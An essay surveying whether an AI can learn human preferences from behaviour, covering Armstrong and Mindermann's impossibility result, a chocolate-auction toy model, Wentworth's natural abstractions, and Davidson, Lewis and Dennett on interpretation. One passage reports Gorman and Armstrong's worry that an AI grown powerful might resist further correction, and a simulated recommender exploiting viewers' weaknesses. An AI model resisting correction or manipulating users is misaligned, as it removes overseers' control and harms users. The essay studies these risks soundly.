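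### Why the labels have to come first

The learner needs labels as well as texts, because writing is behaviour too. Without labels, it can predict that a psychologist would write a particular paper without taking any of the paper as true, much as a voter can predict a dishonest politician's speech without believing it. If the café-goer writes in her diary that she wishes she could break the habit, a learner that models her as perfectly rational will conclude that she wanted to write that sentence. According to Armstrong, treating everyone as rational and their writings as mere acts remains one of the simplest explanations even when the learner has the policy of every human being.

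The learner can't just filter out the lies either. To train a filter, someone has to label which statements were lies, and *Normative assumptions* points out that a labelled database of lies is "just asking humans again".

A wrong initial assumption can be very hard to correct later. In *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* (2022), Armstrong imagines an alien who assumes that humans are sincere when they speak in public and under strong emotion, because this is roughly true of her own species. She finds plenty of support for this assumption. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also behave servilely towards the powerful, which fits the praise better than the mockery. If someone calmly explains her mistake in private, she discounts the explanation because it is calm and private. She also discounts an emotional public announcement, because it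 sounds contrived.

One reader replied that any AI needs some labelled examples of good and bad anyway, and that these would presumably show it which kind of speech to trust. Optimists likewise think that labels given at the outset can teach an AI what years of conversation might not. Armstrong thought it was unclear whether a few trivial assumptions would be enough or whether a learner would need many subtle ones.

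### Labels at a chocolate auction

*Toy model of preference bias and extra information* (2021) gives a small example. A buyer bids for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. The auctioneer first mentions a random number, either 60 or 0, and then announces the milk chocolate as "sweet" or the dark as "sour". The buyer bids €50 for milk after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark, the bids are €40 and €20 respectively.

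The buyer may value milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30, with an anchoring bias that makes the random number pull each bid up or down by €10. Or the buyer may enjoy naming prices close to a number they have just heard. They may also value dark at €40 and milk at €30, with the pleasant word "sweet" adding €10 to a bid and the unpleasant word "sour" taking €10 off. The words could also change how much the buyer enjoys the chocolate. Armstrong lists six combinations of preference and bias that produce exactly the same bids. Identifying the right one takes log₂(6), or about 2.6, bits of information.

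Labelling anchoring as a bias would eliminate the three combinations in which the buyer enjoys naming nearby numbers. Three would remain: the buyer prefers milk chocolate; the buyer prefers dark but lets the words sway the bids; or the buyer prefers dark but enjoys each chocolate more or less depending on the word. Labelling the effect of such words as a bias too would eliminate the last of these.

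An experiment can now separate the other two. Suppose the auctioneer calls the dark chocolate "full-bodied". Leaving aside the effect of the random number, a buyer who prefers milk and ignores the words will still bid €30, while one who prefers dark and is susceptible to pleasant words will bid €50. To interpret the result, the learner must know that "full-bodied" is a compliment, which it could learn from wine reviews. Without the two labels, the experiment would be inconclusive, because some other combination would fit whatever the buyer did.

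A real person has far more than six possible combinations. Armstrong thinks that many of the false ones are simpler than the true one, such as an almost fully rational buyer who steers away from any number they have just heard. We therefore can't use the auction to estimate how many labels we would need to learn a real person's preferences.

### Why people agree about one another

People seem to have a workable set of assumptions, which is the best evidence that one exists. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong gives three judgements that most people would accept. Someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you. Someone who is drunk is worse at carrying out long-term plans. A close friend who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. The people being judged would mostly agree. *Normative assumptions regret* adds that almost everyone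 considers anchoring a bias rather than a human value, and that such judgements often seem to help with prediction.

Armstrong's explanation is that natural selection reuses mental machinery. Different people assess each other with the same type of machinery, and each person tends to assess others with the machinery they use to assess themselves. He turns this into what he then called a normative assumption, that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about that other person's actual preferences and rationality. The assumption is short to state, and it would turn every piece of gossip, character reference and novelist's remark about a motive into evidence. It doesn't require people to be right every time, and Armstrong accepts that their judgements vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one individual.

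He also thinks researchers rely on this assumption without saying so. They choose scenarios and adjust their formal models until the agent behaves like a recognisable human. He does not object to this, provided they admit they are projecting their own judgements onto the agent.

Agreement doesn't show that the shared assumptions are correct, or that they are simple enough to convey in a few examples. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that people's interpretations of each other feel like facts about the world because people instinctively interpret each other in the same way. A commenter on *Humans interpreting humans* found it hopeful that evolution shaped people to display their goals as well as to read them, but wondered how a non-human observer would interpret anger, which could be a friend's passing tantrum, a joke or a commitment to kill.

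### What prediction can contribute

One commenter in *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning type 1 vs type 2* (2020) argued that a nonhuman learner might still form something like the concept of wanting. People learn what a doorknob is from about ten examples, because they already sort what they see into concepts and only need to find out which concept the word refers to. An alien with ten typical examples of human motivation and plenty of unlabelled video could learn "motivation" in the same way, at least for clear cases. One example might be that a person in a normal state of mind who says "I want to do X" is probably motivated to do it.

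Armstrong disagreed, arguing that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations that people put on agents. The commenter answered with the example of a new factory worker whose colleague keeps saying that a machine is "flooping". At those times the machine usually makes a certain noise, or has a loose belt or a gear out of place, and the newcomer picks up the word without a definition. This seems a good reply, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner needs labels, and the commenter's alien has them. It is still unclear whether the alien would have a suitable concept for ten labels to attach to.

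A few examples might be enough if the idea of a preference makes behaviour easier to predict. In the comments on *Learning human preferences: black-box, white-box, and structured white-box access*, a reader told Armstrong that separating out the preferences of two hockey teams makes it much easier to describe the start of the second period, when the teams switch ends. A learner that has noticed that each team tries to put the puck in the other's net has to change only one detail, while one that has memorised which way each player skates must start again. People also revise their plans when they receive new information, and the reader argued that the idea of a preference would help an AI predict those changes just as it helps us.

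Armstrong doubted that the division that best simplifies behaviour would be the one that isolates preferences, since some divisions may be easy for people only because of human theory of mind. But he allowed that they might be easy for an AI too, and thought this worth investigating empirically. In the hockey example, separating goals from skills does help a predictor, because the skills stay the same while the target changes. But the separation doesn't show whether the teams want to win or lose, since two teams that each wanted to lose, and were very bad at losing, would play the same game. A label would settle that, and providing it would take very little effort once the learner had made the division.

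John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar argument at greater length in *Alignment By Default* (2020). Some concepts, such as "tree", are *natural abstractions*, which keep the information that matters at a distance and discard the rest, such as the position of every molecule in the bark. Neural networks trained to predict often represent "tree" very simply, sometimes with a single neuron. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent human values in a similarly simple way. Labels would then only have to identify a concept the system already had, so even noisy labels might be enough.

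He was much less confident about the pointing, because the labels must be good enough to lead the system to human values, but not so good that it learns to model how people produce the labels instead. Even if the simple representation existed, he gave only a 10–20% chance that a system would end up aligned by this route. These are one researcher's estimates. Alignment also demands more than the optimistic scenario, since the system must act on people's preferences as well as identify them.

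Other assumptions can help the learner decide which part of its model to call a preference. If it knows only that beliefs and preferences both respond to observations and both influence actions, it could swap the two labels without contradicting anything it knows. Armstrong proposes assuming that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, which lets the learner tell them apart. A notice on the café door changes the woman's belief in a second, while her liking for noodles may last for years. This rule has limits, because habits also change slowly and the reward function of someone who wants nothing never changes at all. The learner must also decide what counts as a change. Armstrong notes that wanting food when hungry could be a preference that comes and goes with hunger, or a constant preference for eating when hungry, and the assumption fits only the second reading.

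### Does one category bring the others with it?

In his exchange about hockey, Armstrong mentioned an "informal equivalence result" that if any one element, such as preferences or theory of mind, is easy to deduce, then all the others are too. If so, optimists would need to find an easy way to deduce only one of them.

Armstrong argues that a few examples could be enough if the part of the brain that interprets other people is sufficiently separable from the rest. An algorithm could then use the examples and an encyclopaedia page on theory of mind to extract a reasonable copy of that part, and apply the copy to separate anyone's beliefs, preferences and biases reasonably well. This seems right, although the copy would reproduce people's mistakes about each other.

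Inferences in the other directions are weaker. If a learner knows that the café-goer wants noodles, it can tell that her walk failed, but not whether the cause was old information or habit. If it knows that she believes the café is open, it still can't rule out that she is going for the canal. If it knows that she has no biases, many reward functions still fit her behaviour, as they do for any perfectly rational agent. Knowing two of the three can be enough, because her preferences and beliefs together determine, by definition, which of her choices show a bias.

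So the equivalence fails for separate facts about one person, but it is more plausible for general methods. A learner that could identify any stranger's preferences from their behaviour would have to allow for false beliefs and mistakes, so it would already have much of a theory of mind. Armstrong does not prove even this version, but the idea gives optimists some reason to expect that labels for one category would reduce the number needed for the others.

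### Comparing what people do with what they approve of

Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post about the two scenarios, proposed another way to use fewer labels, based on the fact that people sometimes disapprove of what they do. If the same preferences and beliefs produce both the act and the judgement, any difference between the two must come from bias. Martin's example is that people discount the future more steeply in their choices than in their stated preferences.

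Take the person who smokes on nine days out of ten. In the noisily rational model with β set to 1, their actions put smoking 2.2 units above abstaining. Suppose that when asked each evening which they would approve of, they choose abstaining nine times out of ten, which puts smoking 2.2 units below. Let u be their real preference for smoking over abstaining, b the bias in their actions and c the bias in their approval:

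u + b = 2.2
u + c = −2.2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives b − c = 4.4, whatever u is. If the same person also drinks coffee on nine days out of ten and approves of it just as often, the difference for coffee is zero. The learner therefore has reason to look for a bias in the smoking but not in the coffee drinking.

It doesn't determine u. If approval is unbiased, c is 0 and u is −2.2, so the person really wants to quit. If the actions are unbiased, b is 0 and u is 2.2, so the person wants to smoke and disapproves only to sound respectable. A label indicating that temptation distorts actions more than approval would favour the first reading, but it would not give the exact value of u. Martin expected that a learner would still need labels, perhaps far fewer, and thought that how many fewer was an empirical question.

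He described approval as a second channel, technically external to observing behaviour. But answering a question is also an act, so a person's full policy already includes their answers, and the impossibility result applies to those answers too. Comparing the two channels is informative because we assume that both express the same preferences.

Martin thought the method could help even in the pessimistic scenario, but only if biases differ between the two channels more than preferences and beliefs do. If the smoker truly wants a cigarette at noon and truly wants not to have had one by evening, some or all of the 4.4 units reflect a change in preference, and the learner will mistake it for bias. A bias that affects both channels equally causes the opposite error. If familiarity makes coffee seem better both when the person drinks it and when they judge it, b equals c, and the learner will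 mistake the effect for a preference.

As a first test, Martin suggested training one system on what people do and another on what they approve of, to see whether the two act differently. If they didn't, approval data could make the estimates more precise but would not reduce their bias.

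## The pessimistic scenario: the categories are entangled

All the optimistic proposals assume that a learner that has studied the smoker's policy closely will already represent something that roughly tracks what the smoker wants, and only needs a label for it. In the pessimistic scenario, every pattern the learner finds in the behaviour is a blend of wants, beliefs and errors, so it has no separate representation of wants to label.

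Armstrong illustrates this with principal component analysis, a method that finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in data. He expects that if it were applied to a person's policy, each component would mix preferences, beliefs and biases. He presents this as a consequence of the impossibility result, because pure components would make the categories easy to separate. But the proof shows only that an observer can't identify from behaviour alone which component is the preference. There might still be a pure component that lacks a label, as in the hockey example, where a learner could separate goals from skills and then need only one label. Whether the components are pure or mixed is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists depends on it.

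### Five biases with little in common

Armstrong names anchoring, racial bias, hindsight bias, the illusion of control and naive realism as biases that seem to differ in kind. A manager who hires staff could have all five. Her salary offers move towards whatever number she has just heard (anchoring). She marks some applicants down because of their race (racial bias). When a new employee quits, she wrongly remembers having expected it (hindsight bias). She believes her pep talks raise sales, which depend on the weather (the illusion of control). She treats her opinion of an applicant as fact, so she assumes that colleagues who disagree are ignorant or prejudiced (naive realism).

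Her hindsight bias is a false memory of what she used to believe, and her illusion of control is a false belief about causes. Her racial bias need not involve a false belief. It may consist only of ranking one applicant above another, which would make it resemble her preference for punctual applicants more than her false memory. A learner that sorted by resemblance would group the racial bias with the preference for punctuality. In *Anchoring vs Taste*, Armstrong calls anchoring formally similar to a taste, so the learner might group anchoring with her preferences too.

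Armstrong's *What are biases anyway* (2021) describes the problem in terms of type signatures, which in programming specify what kind of input a function takes and what kind of output it returns. Preferences have only a few types, mainly rankings and numerical scores, while biases have many. Someone who works out only some of the consequences of a decision is using a simplified method of prediction. Someone with akrasia, or weakness of will, gives short-term wants too much weight. A prejudice that a person would rather not have has the same type as a preference. When a recommender system draws people towards more and more extreme videos, their preferences change, and Armstrong counts the whole feedback loop as a bias.

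Even a preference that someone endorses can become a bias. People's preferences conflict, so anyone who combines them into a single reward function must sacrifice some. Suppose a man values both candour and tact, and the combined function favours tact. His candid remarks then count as departures from his preferences, although he still values candour as much as before.

Armstrong and Mindermann's planner can contain all of these, but that doesn't give a learner a common feature to look for. Definitions don't help much either. If a bias is a departure from what best serves a person's preferences, the learner has to know the preferences first. But Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's paper on libertarian paternalism, which Armstrong cites, defines preferences as what people would choose with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and full self-control, so the learner would need to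 know the biases to work out the preferences.

Some apparent biases may be beliefs. Dean, Enke and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Points as Information*, model people who are unsure how much they value things but can tell whether an option is better or worse than some reference point. The model produces "coherent arbitrariness", in which an arbitrary starting figure affects the prices people name, but those prices still relate to each other sensibly. So this effect, known as anchoring, could plausibly be classed as a preference, a belief or a bias. Conjecture's *Biases are engines of cognition* (2022) argues that human thinking is made of biases, each of which exploits some regularity in the world. If that is right, a learner that removed the biases to find the underlying preferences would also remove much of the thinking.

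Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers a helper that has a person's complete policy and unlimited computing power. The helper can imitate the person perfectly, but to do better, it needs a model of human error to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano calls this model "the main affair" and doubts that it would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Cognitive scientists might eventually work out what the person wants, but he thinks they are much more likely to find that the question "wasn't well defined".

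The variety of biases is good evidence that a learner won't grasp "bias" as a single category from a few examples. It is weaker evidence that preferences can't be learned, since a dozen kinds of bias would still be few enough for people to label separately. Sammy Martin also pointed out that racial bias, at least, appears in what people do but not in what they approve of, so comparing the two could reveal it. The comparison would probably miss naive realism, because the manager would be as sure of her own objectivity when she reviewed her decisions as when she made them.

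### What it takes to read one sentence

Optimists expect the learner to fill the gaps by reading. Armstrong considers the claim, which a website attributes to the Greek historian Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace.

Taken literally, this is a precise statement about preferences. If peace scores 0 and war scores −10, civil strife scores −20. A sensible reader would not take those numbers from it, and would want to know whether Herodotus really wrote the sentence, what he had lived through, and how warfare and people's preferences have changed since. She might suspect that he was urging the Greeks to stay united, and that the neat proportion was rhetoric. To infer even this one preference, she needs a good deal of theory of mind: knowledge of how people exaggerate, what experience teaches them, and how their words relate to their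 wants.

Psychology papers have the same problem, because psychologists write for human readers and leave out the assumptions that those readers will supply for themselves.

Even if the missing assumptions are in people's heads, the learner could not extract them without already making the distinctions it is trying to learn. The part of the mind that interprets other people is itself part of a person. To isolate it, the learner would have to distinguish a sincere judgement of someone's motives from flattery, from error, and from the judge's own wants, which Armstrong thinks people routinely project onto others. Armstrong concludes that, in the pessimistic scenario, a learner would already need human theory of mind to work out what human theory of mind is.

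Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because an AI must still translate their answers into values. Armstrong makes this point in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* A commenter objected that a human, Alice, could help an alien without causing an existential catastrophe, even if she made mistakes. Armstrong thought that without an alien theory of mind, Alice would only project human assumptions onto the alien. The commenter answered that she would learn the alien's theory of mind first and act very cautiously until she had, and found it surprising that a very intelligent Alice might be unable to learn it.

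The commenter has a point, because circularity doesn't always prevent learning. People who know a few hundred words of a language can use them to understand explanations of other words. The Herodotus example shows that a learner with no theory of mind can't begin to acquire one by reading, but it doesn't show how much the learner would gain from a few labels.

### Why more intelligence may not help

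Armstrong argues that the problem of inferring human preferences may be badly posed, in which case no amount of intelligence would let a machine solve it, even though people read each other easily. He compares it to sorting images. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learner with unlimited computing power, would still fail if people gave it wrong labels, such as "dog" for cats, or too few examples of ambiguous cases.

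In his AXRP interview, Armstrong described a task that shows how labelled examples can give a learner too little information. Each image has one handwritten digit above another. Two zeros are labelled "zero", and two ones are labelled "one". When the learner then sees a zero above a one, it could go by the top digit, the bottom digit, or a single curve in either. All of these rules fit every labelled image, so more reasoning won't reveal which one people meant.

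One more label would resolve the ambiguity in this example, so it is easier than the problem pessimists have in mind. Whoever set the task can say that the top digit counts. With preferences and biases, people may have no rule to give. They agree about clear cases but not about others, and a more intelligent learner can't discover a boundary that people haven't settled. In *Three anchorings*, for example, Armstrong expects people to disagree about whether it is a bias to pay less for the same chocolates when the vendor is rude.

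### Rescuing the wrong explanation

Armstrong's chocolate auction shows how a wrong explanation can still fit new evidence. The random number may affect the buyer's bids through anchoring, or because the buyer enjoys naming prices close to it.

Suppose the buyer may now choose the number. Someone who enjoys naming nearby prices should choose 0, which lets them enjoy naming a low price. Someone who knows they are prone to anchoring should choose what they would have bid anyway, such as 40 for milk chocolate, so that the number does no harm. (Someone unaware of the bias might choose at random.)

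If the buyer chooses 40, anchoring seems to be the better explanation. But the buyer could still be fully rational if they also enjoy stating their true valuation whenever someone asks for a number. This explanation requires three separate preferences (for milk chocolate, for nearby prices and for stating true valuations on request), and most people would find it contrived.

Armstrong argues that it seems contrived only because we already assume that buyers want money, pursue it fairly efficiently, and either think the announced number is irrelevant or can correct for it. He compares this to how Thor can seem a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations, although Thor is much more complicated.

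He adds that full rationality looks simpler compared with other explanations as the number of situations grows. This depends on the unproved claim that a person's real preferences and biases take longer to describe than their behaviour. Even without that claim, the buyer can still be explained as rational, because some extra liking will account for whichever number they choose.

### Corrections that reach only a little further

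In the optimistic scenario, labels made the auction informative only because each label covered the right cases. Suppose a learner is told that the random number's effect is a bias, and generalises this to any remark by the auctioneer that changes a bid. It will classify the effects of new random numbers correctly. But if the auctioneer says that the chocolate is stale and the bid falls by €10, the learner will wrongly classify that as a bias too.

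A programmer corrects the learner by telling it that descriptions of the chocolate are relevant. The learner now treats the extra €10 for the word "sweet" as a real preference, even if the buyer is only responding to a pleasant word. After another correction, it can handle flattering words. Then the auctioneer says that the chocolate cost €80 last week. This remark might act as an anchor, but it also hints at quality, and none of the labels covers it.

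Armstrong predicts that, in the pessimistic scenario, each correction will help the learner a little, but it will still make large errors or encounter adversarial examples wherever it lacks labels. Adversarial examples are cases that fool the learner because its categories differ from the human ones.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, explain why programmers would end up repeatedly revising the assumptions they give an AI. The AI needs many types of assumptions, including ones about how to read emotions, the assumption that moral values outrank tastes, and the assumption that a person would want to lose their unconscious prejudices. People often don't realise that they hold these assumptions, and a complete list would be too complex to write by hand. Programmers would therefore try a few, see what the AI does, and refine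 them. Gorman and Armstrong worry that an AI that became powerful before the programmers finished might resist further correction.

Gorman and Armstrong's simulation of a video recommender gives some idea of the harm that confusing the categories could do. Each day, the system offers a viewer one of 1,000 videos. The viewer's chance of watching to the end depends equally on how well the video suits their preferences and how well tricks such as cliffhangers exploit their weaknesses. When a system given both the preferences and the weaknesses picked the video most likely to be watched to the end, the viewer finished it about 77% of the time. Their average reward was −2.4, where 0 was the value of doing something else. When a system picked the video the viewer would most enjoy, they finished it only about 46% of the time, but the reward was about +3. A learner that counted everything that holds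 attention as a preference would behave like the first system. The exact rewards depend on how Gorman and Armstrong valued the viewer's other activities.

### Extending categories to new cases

Armstrong's later work on concept extrapolation aims to prevent this kind of failure. The learner generates several categories that fit the labels, then checks for new cases that fit some of them but not others. In one test, smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces have "sad". When given images where the word doesn't match the face, the system should treat both the expression and the text as possible meanings of the labels.

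Armstrong thinks choosing between the candidates is easier than having the right one among them, and he regards asking a person to choose as a stopgap for current systems. If a system is unsure whether people want actual happy humans or videos of happy humans, he thinks most of the problem is solved. In the auction, the right candidate would be how much the buyer really values the chocolate, and pessimists doubt that a learner could isolate this. Armstrong says no theory shows that extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail.

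In at least one setting, the simple video game CoinRun, slightly more varied examples helped a great deal. The player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained on the standard levels learned to run to the end, and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. Another agent, trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level, could find them anywhere. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues solved the same problem with an agent that works out how to extend an underdefined goal to new situations. These results show that a learner can generalise far beyond its examples, but a coin is a distinct object, and people agree on what it means to collect one.

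A better test of the pessimistic scenario would use cases where preferences and biases resemble each other. Researchers could label examples of anchoring and akrasia but none of racial bias, hindsight bias or naive realism, and then check whether the learner classified those as people do. The test would need cases that people agree on, set in unfamiliar situations so that the learner couldn't pass by recalling a textbook. Success would count against the scenario, especially if correcting the learner's mistake about chocolate also fixed its mistakes about hiring. Steady improvement in more capable systems given the same labels would also count against it, since pessimists expect extra intelligence not to help.

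## Views that there is no hidden division to find, or no need to find it

A learner that passed such a test would sort the manager's acts into wants, beliefs and biases as people do, but that would not show that the division exists in the manager herself. Optimists and pessimists both tend to talk as if it does, and as if a helpful machine has to find it. But philosophers in one tradition hold that the interpreter makes the division while trying to make sense of someone, and some AI researchers think a machine can do without much of it.

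### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

*Radical interpretation* means working out what someone means, believes and wants with no prior knowledge of these things. The philosopher Donald Davidson took the idea from W. V. Quine's thought experiment about translating an unknown language. A stranger makes the same sound whenever a rabbit runs past. An interpreter could work out what the sound meant if she knew what the stranger believed, or what he believed if she knew what the sound meant, but she knows neither. Davidson concluded in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that she has to work out the meaning and the beliefs at the same time. Inferring preferences from behaviour poses the same problem, because what someone wants and how they pursue it are both unknown.

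Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that the stranger's beliefs are mostly consistent and, by the interpreter's own standards, mostly true. There is a rabbit, so the stranger probably believes there is one, so the sound is probably about rabbits. The interpreter tries that meaning in other sentences. Where the result makes no sense, she revises the beliefs she has attributed to the stranger, then the meanings, and repeats this until neither needs further change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that she may have to give up any particular attribution, but not charity itself, because Davidson thought all interpretation presupposes it.

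Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave desires a larger role. His interpreter has all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including his movements, the light and sound that reach him, every particle in his body, his whole past, and what he would do if things were different. This is more information than Karl's policy or white-box knowledge of him would provide. The interpreter must use it to work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts make it true that Karl wants something, and wasn't offering a practical method.

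Lewis's answer relies on what he called our common-sense theory of persons, a mass of platitudes about how beliefs, desires, perceptions and acts normally fit together. Karl's beliefs and desires are, by definition, whatever roughly conforms to this theory. Two of Lewis's six constraints matter most here. *Rationalization* requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. *Charity* requires that he believe and desire what he ought to, which in practice means what we would believe and desire in his place. The other four mostly concern Karl's language.

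How we explain the café-goer's walk depends on which version of charity we use. A crude version gives her our own beliefs, so she must know, as we do, that the café has closed, and rationalization then implies that she is walking there for the canal. Lewis preferred a version in which she and we learn from evidence in the same way, but may hold different beliefs because we have seen different things. She hasn't seen a notice, so she believes the café is open. Charity about desires similarly assumes that she and we share basic values, but may have different desires because our beliefs differ. Most people like to eat when they are hungry, so a desire for noodles becomes a good explanation of her walk. The values need only match approximately, since upbringing affects them, and Karl, for example, may or may not have learned to like raw eel.

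Many people like canals too, so the principle of charity alone isn't enough to choose between the canal and the noodles, but it counts heavily against a love of touching lamp posts.

### Is charity a structural assumption?

Lewis's constraints exclude all three degenerate decompositions. In the indifferent one, the woman has no reasons for anything she does. In the greedy one, her reasons are strange, since she wants each movement for its own sake and we would not. In the anti-greedy one, she hates everything she does. On Lewis's view, these aren't rival theories of her desires, because nothing that violates the platitudes so badly would count as a desire.

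Charity is still a structural assumption in Armstrong's sense, because observation alone can't supply it. Observation may confirm Lewis's empirical claim that nearly every human has some set of beliefs and desires that fits the platitudes. But the desires in that set count as the person's real desires only by definition, and a machine has to get that definition from a source other than observation.

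Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, object that what counts as a charitable interpretation depends on the interpreter. Three interpreters with different beliefs and desires would each read the same woman charitably and reach different conclusions. A machine without human wants would have no such wants of its own to attribute to her. They add that Lewis's version of charity requires the interpreter to know what she has taken as evidence and how likely she thought things were beforehand, which are already facts about her mind.

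Charity helps least when it conflicts with rationalization. Lewis gives the example of a compulsive thief with confused desires. The thief's acts make sense only if he wants the things he steals, but few of us would want them in his place. No interpretation satisfies both constraints fully, and different compromises imply different desires. The smoker who wishes to quit presents the same difficulty. Lewis accepted this kind of indeterminacy, but he refused to accept that two very different interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, it would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints.

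Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't provide such a proof, because their absurd decompositions violate the constraints Lewis already had. But Lewis's reply leaves the list of constraints open-ended, and optimists and pessimists disagree about how long that list is.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The *physical stance* uses its material and the laws of physics. The *design stance* uses what it is for, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Someone taking this stance assumes that people have a standard set of basic desires, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of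 pain. The stance allows for false beliefs and self-destructive desires, but each of them needs a special explanation.

For Dennett, having beliefs and desires just means being a system that this strategy predicts reliably and in detail. He doesn't think that makes them imaginary. He imagines Martians who use physics to predict every finger movement a stockbroker makes while ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They would miss a real pattern if they didn't also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Anyone is free to use the strategy or not, but how well it works is an objective matter. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but that wouldn't predict anything we didn't already know.

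Armstrong agrees with much of this. He holds that "this person has these preferences" is an interpretation that someone adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world. But his purpose is to satisfy preferences, whereas Dennett's is to predict behaviour. Armstrong suggests that the two purposes seem the same to us because our own goals, the goals we endorse on reflection and our expectations of other people all evolved together. Someone who uses empathy to work out a friend's goals therefore also predicts the friend's behaviour better. Armstrong says that a machine without that empathy might judge everyone fully rational, and that it would not be wrong to do so.

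Dennett grants that two interpretations may tie, but he considers radically different ones "practically negligible" for human beings. He gives the example of a thermostat, whose internal state could represent the temperature of a room, the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, depending on what it is connected to. If we give it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, far fewer interpretations fit. This is a good argument about what beliefs represent, but it doesn't rule out a decomposition that reverses both the planner and every reward, because that leaves all the person's connections to the world unchanged. Dennett excludes the reversed reading by telling the interpreter to attribute the desires a person *ought* to have, which again relies on the principle of charity.

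### If no part of the agent is its preferences

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether an agent needs to have a part that deserves the label "preferences". Perhaps its program has parameters a, b, c, d and so on, and

preferences = f(a, b, c, d, …)

where only onlookers ever calculate f. A country's inflation rate works like this. It depends on what shops charge, but no shop contains it, and statisticians who weight the goods differently get different rates. If preferences are similar, someone could correctly label every part of the woman's brain and still not know what she wants until they had chosen f.

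Byrnes also noticed that one can always write a program with the same behaviour that calculates "preferences" and immediately deletes the result, so the presence of such a calculation would prove little. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting the agent. He thought they might still turn out to be a natural abstraction once people had put some effort into defining them. (Whether brains in fact handle wants separately is a question for neuroscience.)

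If Byrnes is right, labelled examples teach the learner f instead of directing it to something in the person. Optimists can still hope that f is simple enough to learn from a few examples, and pessimists can expect it to be hopelessly complicated, so their dispute remains open. The idea that the interpreter makes the division mainly undermines the hope that a good enough brain scan would make labels unnecessary.

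### When rival readings recommend the same help

Davidson thought that more than one interpretation will always fit a person equally well. He compared this to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Some of the ambiguity in preferences is harmless in the same way, since doubling every reward does not change what a helper would do.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a harder case of Davidson's, in which someone calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green, or she may mean blue and have a false belief about emeralds. Davidson held that no fact about the world settles which is true. If she orders "blue" paint and is delighted when green paint arrives, either she got what she wanted or she mistakenly believes the paint is blue. The supplier still has to choose between these interpretations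 to decide which colour to send next time.

Often a helper can avoid choosing between readings of a person's behaviour. Whatever the café-goer's reasons, it can tell her that the café has closed. If she wants noodles, this saves her a wasted walk. If she likes the canal, she will go anyway, and if she is acting from habit, she has a reason to think again. A taxi to the café, by contrast, would be useless on the first reading and spoil a pleasant walk on the second. A cautious helper could compare plans by their worst regret across the readings that people would accept. Once charity rules out the reversed reward functions, the discouraging bound on worst-case regret no longer applies, and some plans may do well on every remaining reading.

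When the smoker asks for a cigarette, the acceptable readings support opposite responses. If there is no fact about what the smoker really wants, a machine makes no factual mistake whether it hands one over or refuses, but either way it settles something that the smoker's own behaviour and character left open. Dennett says that there may be no fact about what a person in such a muddle believes or wants, but that when and why this happens is an objective matter. His view suggests that a machine might do better to learn to recognise these cases and leave the decision to the person.

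### Aiming at something other than preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences would be the wrong target even if a machine could identify them. A preference ranks one option above another. People form these rankings from reasons and from values such as honesty, beauty or health, so a system that learns only the rankings can't tell how a person would rank new options.

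People sometimes can't rank two options. The paper gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equally good. A single reward function has to score both, so it will imply a preference or a tie where the person has neither. Preferences also change over time and conflict across contexts, so it is unclear which ones a machine should satisfy.

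The paper proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people affected. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a *good assistant*, much as a good pharmacist follows rules that don't depend on what each customer most wants.

This approach does simplify the problem for narrow roles. A pharmacy's ordering system could apply agreed rules about nicotine patches without any theory of the smoker. The approach works less well for a general assistant, which has to be helpful. According to the paper, judging helpfulness involves estimating the goals of the person being helped and asking whether an action furthered them. The assistant must then decide whether the café-goer's goal is noodles or the canal, so applying the standard of helpfulness still requires separating the person's preferences from their beliefs and biases.

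The paper still expects machines to account for human error. It recommends assuming *resource rationality*, meaning that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. A system with this assumption gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought, and the paper suggests that it may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found. The assumption would certainly count against an anti-rational planner, since carefully choosing the worst option wastes effort. But it does so because it is a fairly strong structural assumption. It fits a smoker who thinks for a week and resolves to quit, but not someone who spends the same week finding excuses to break a promise.

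### The danger of knowing people's weaknesses

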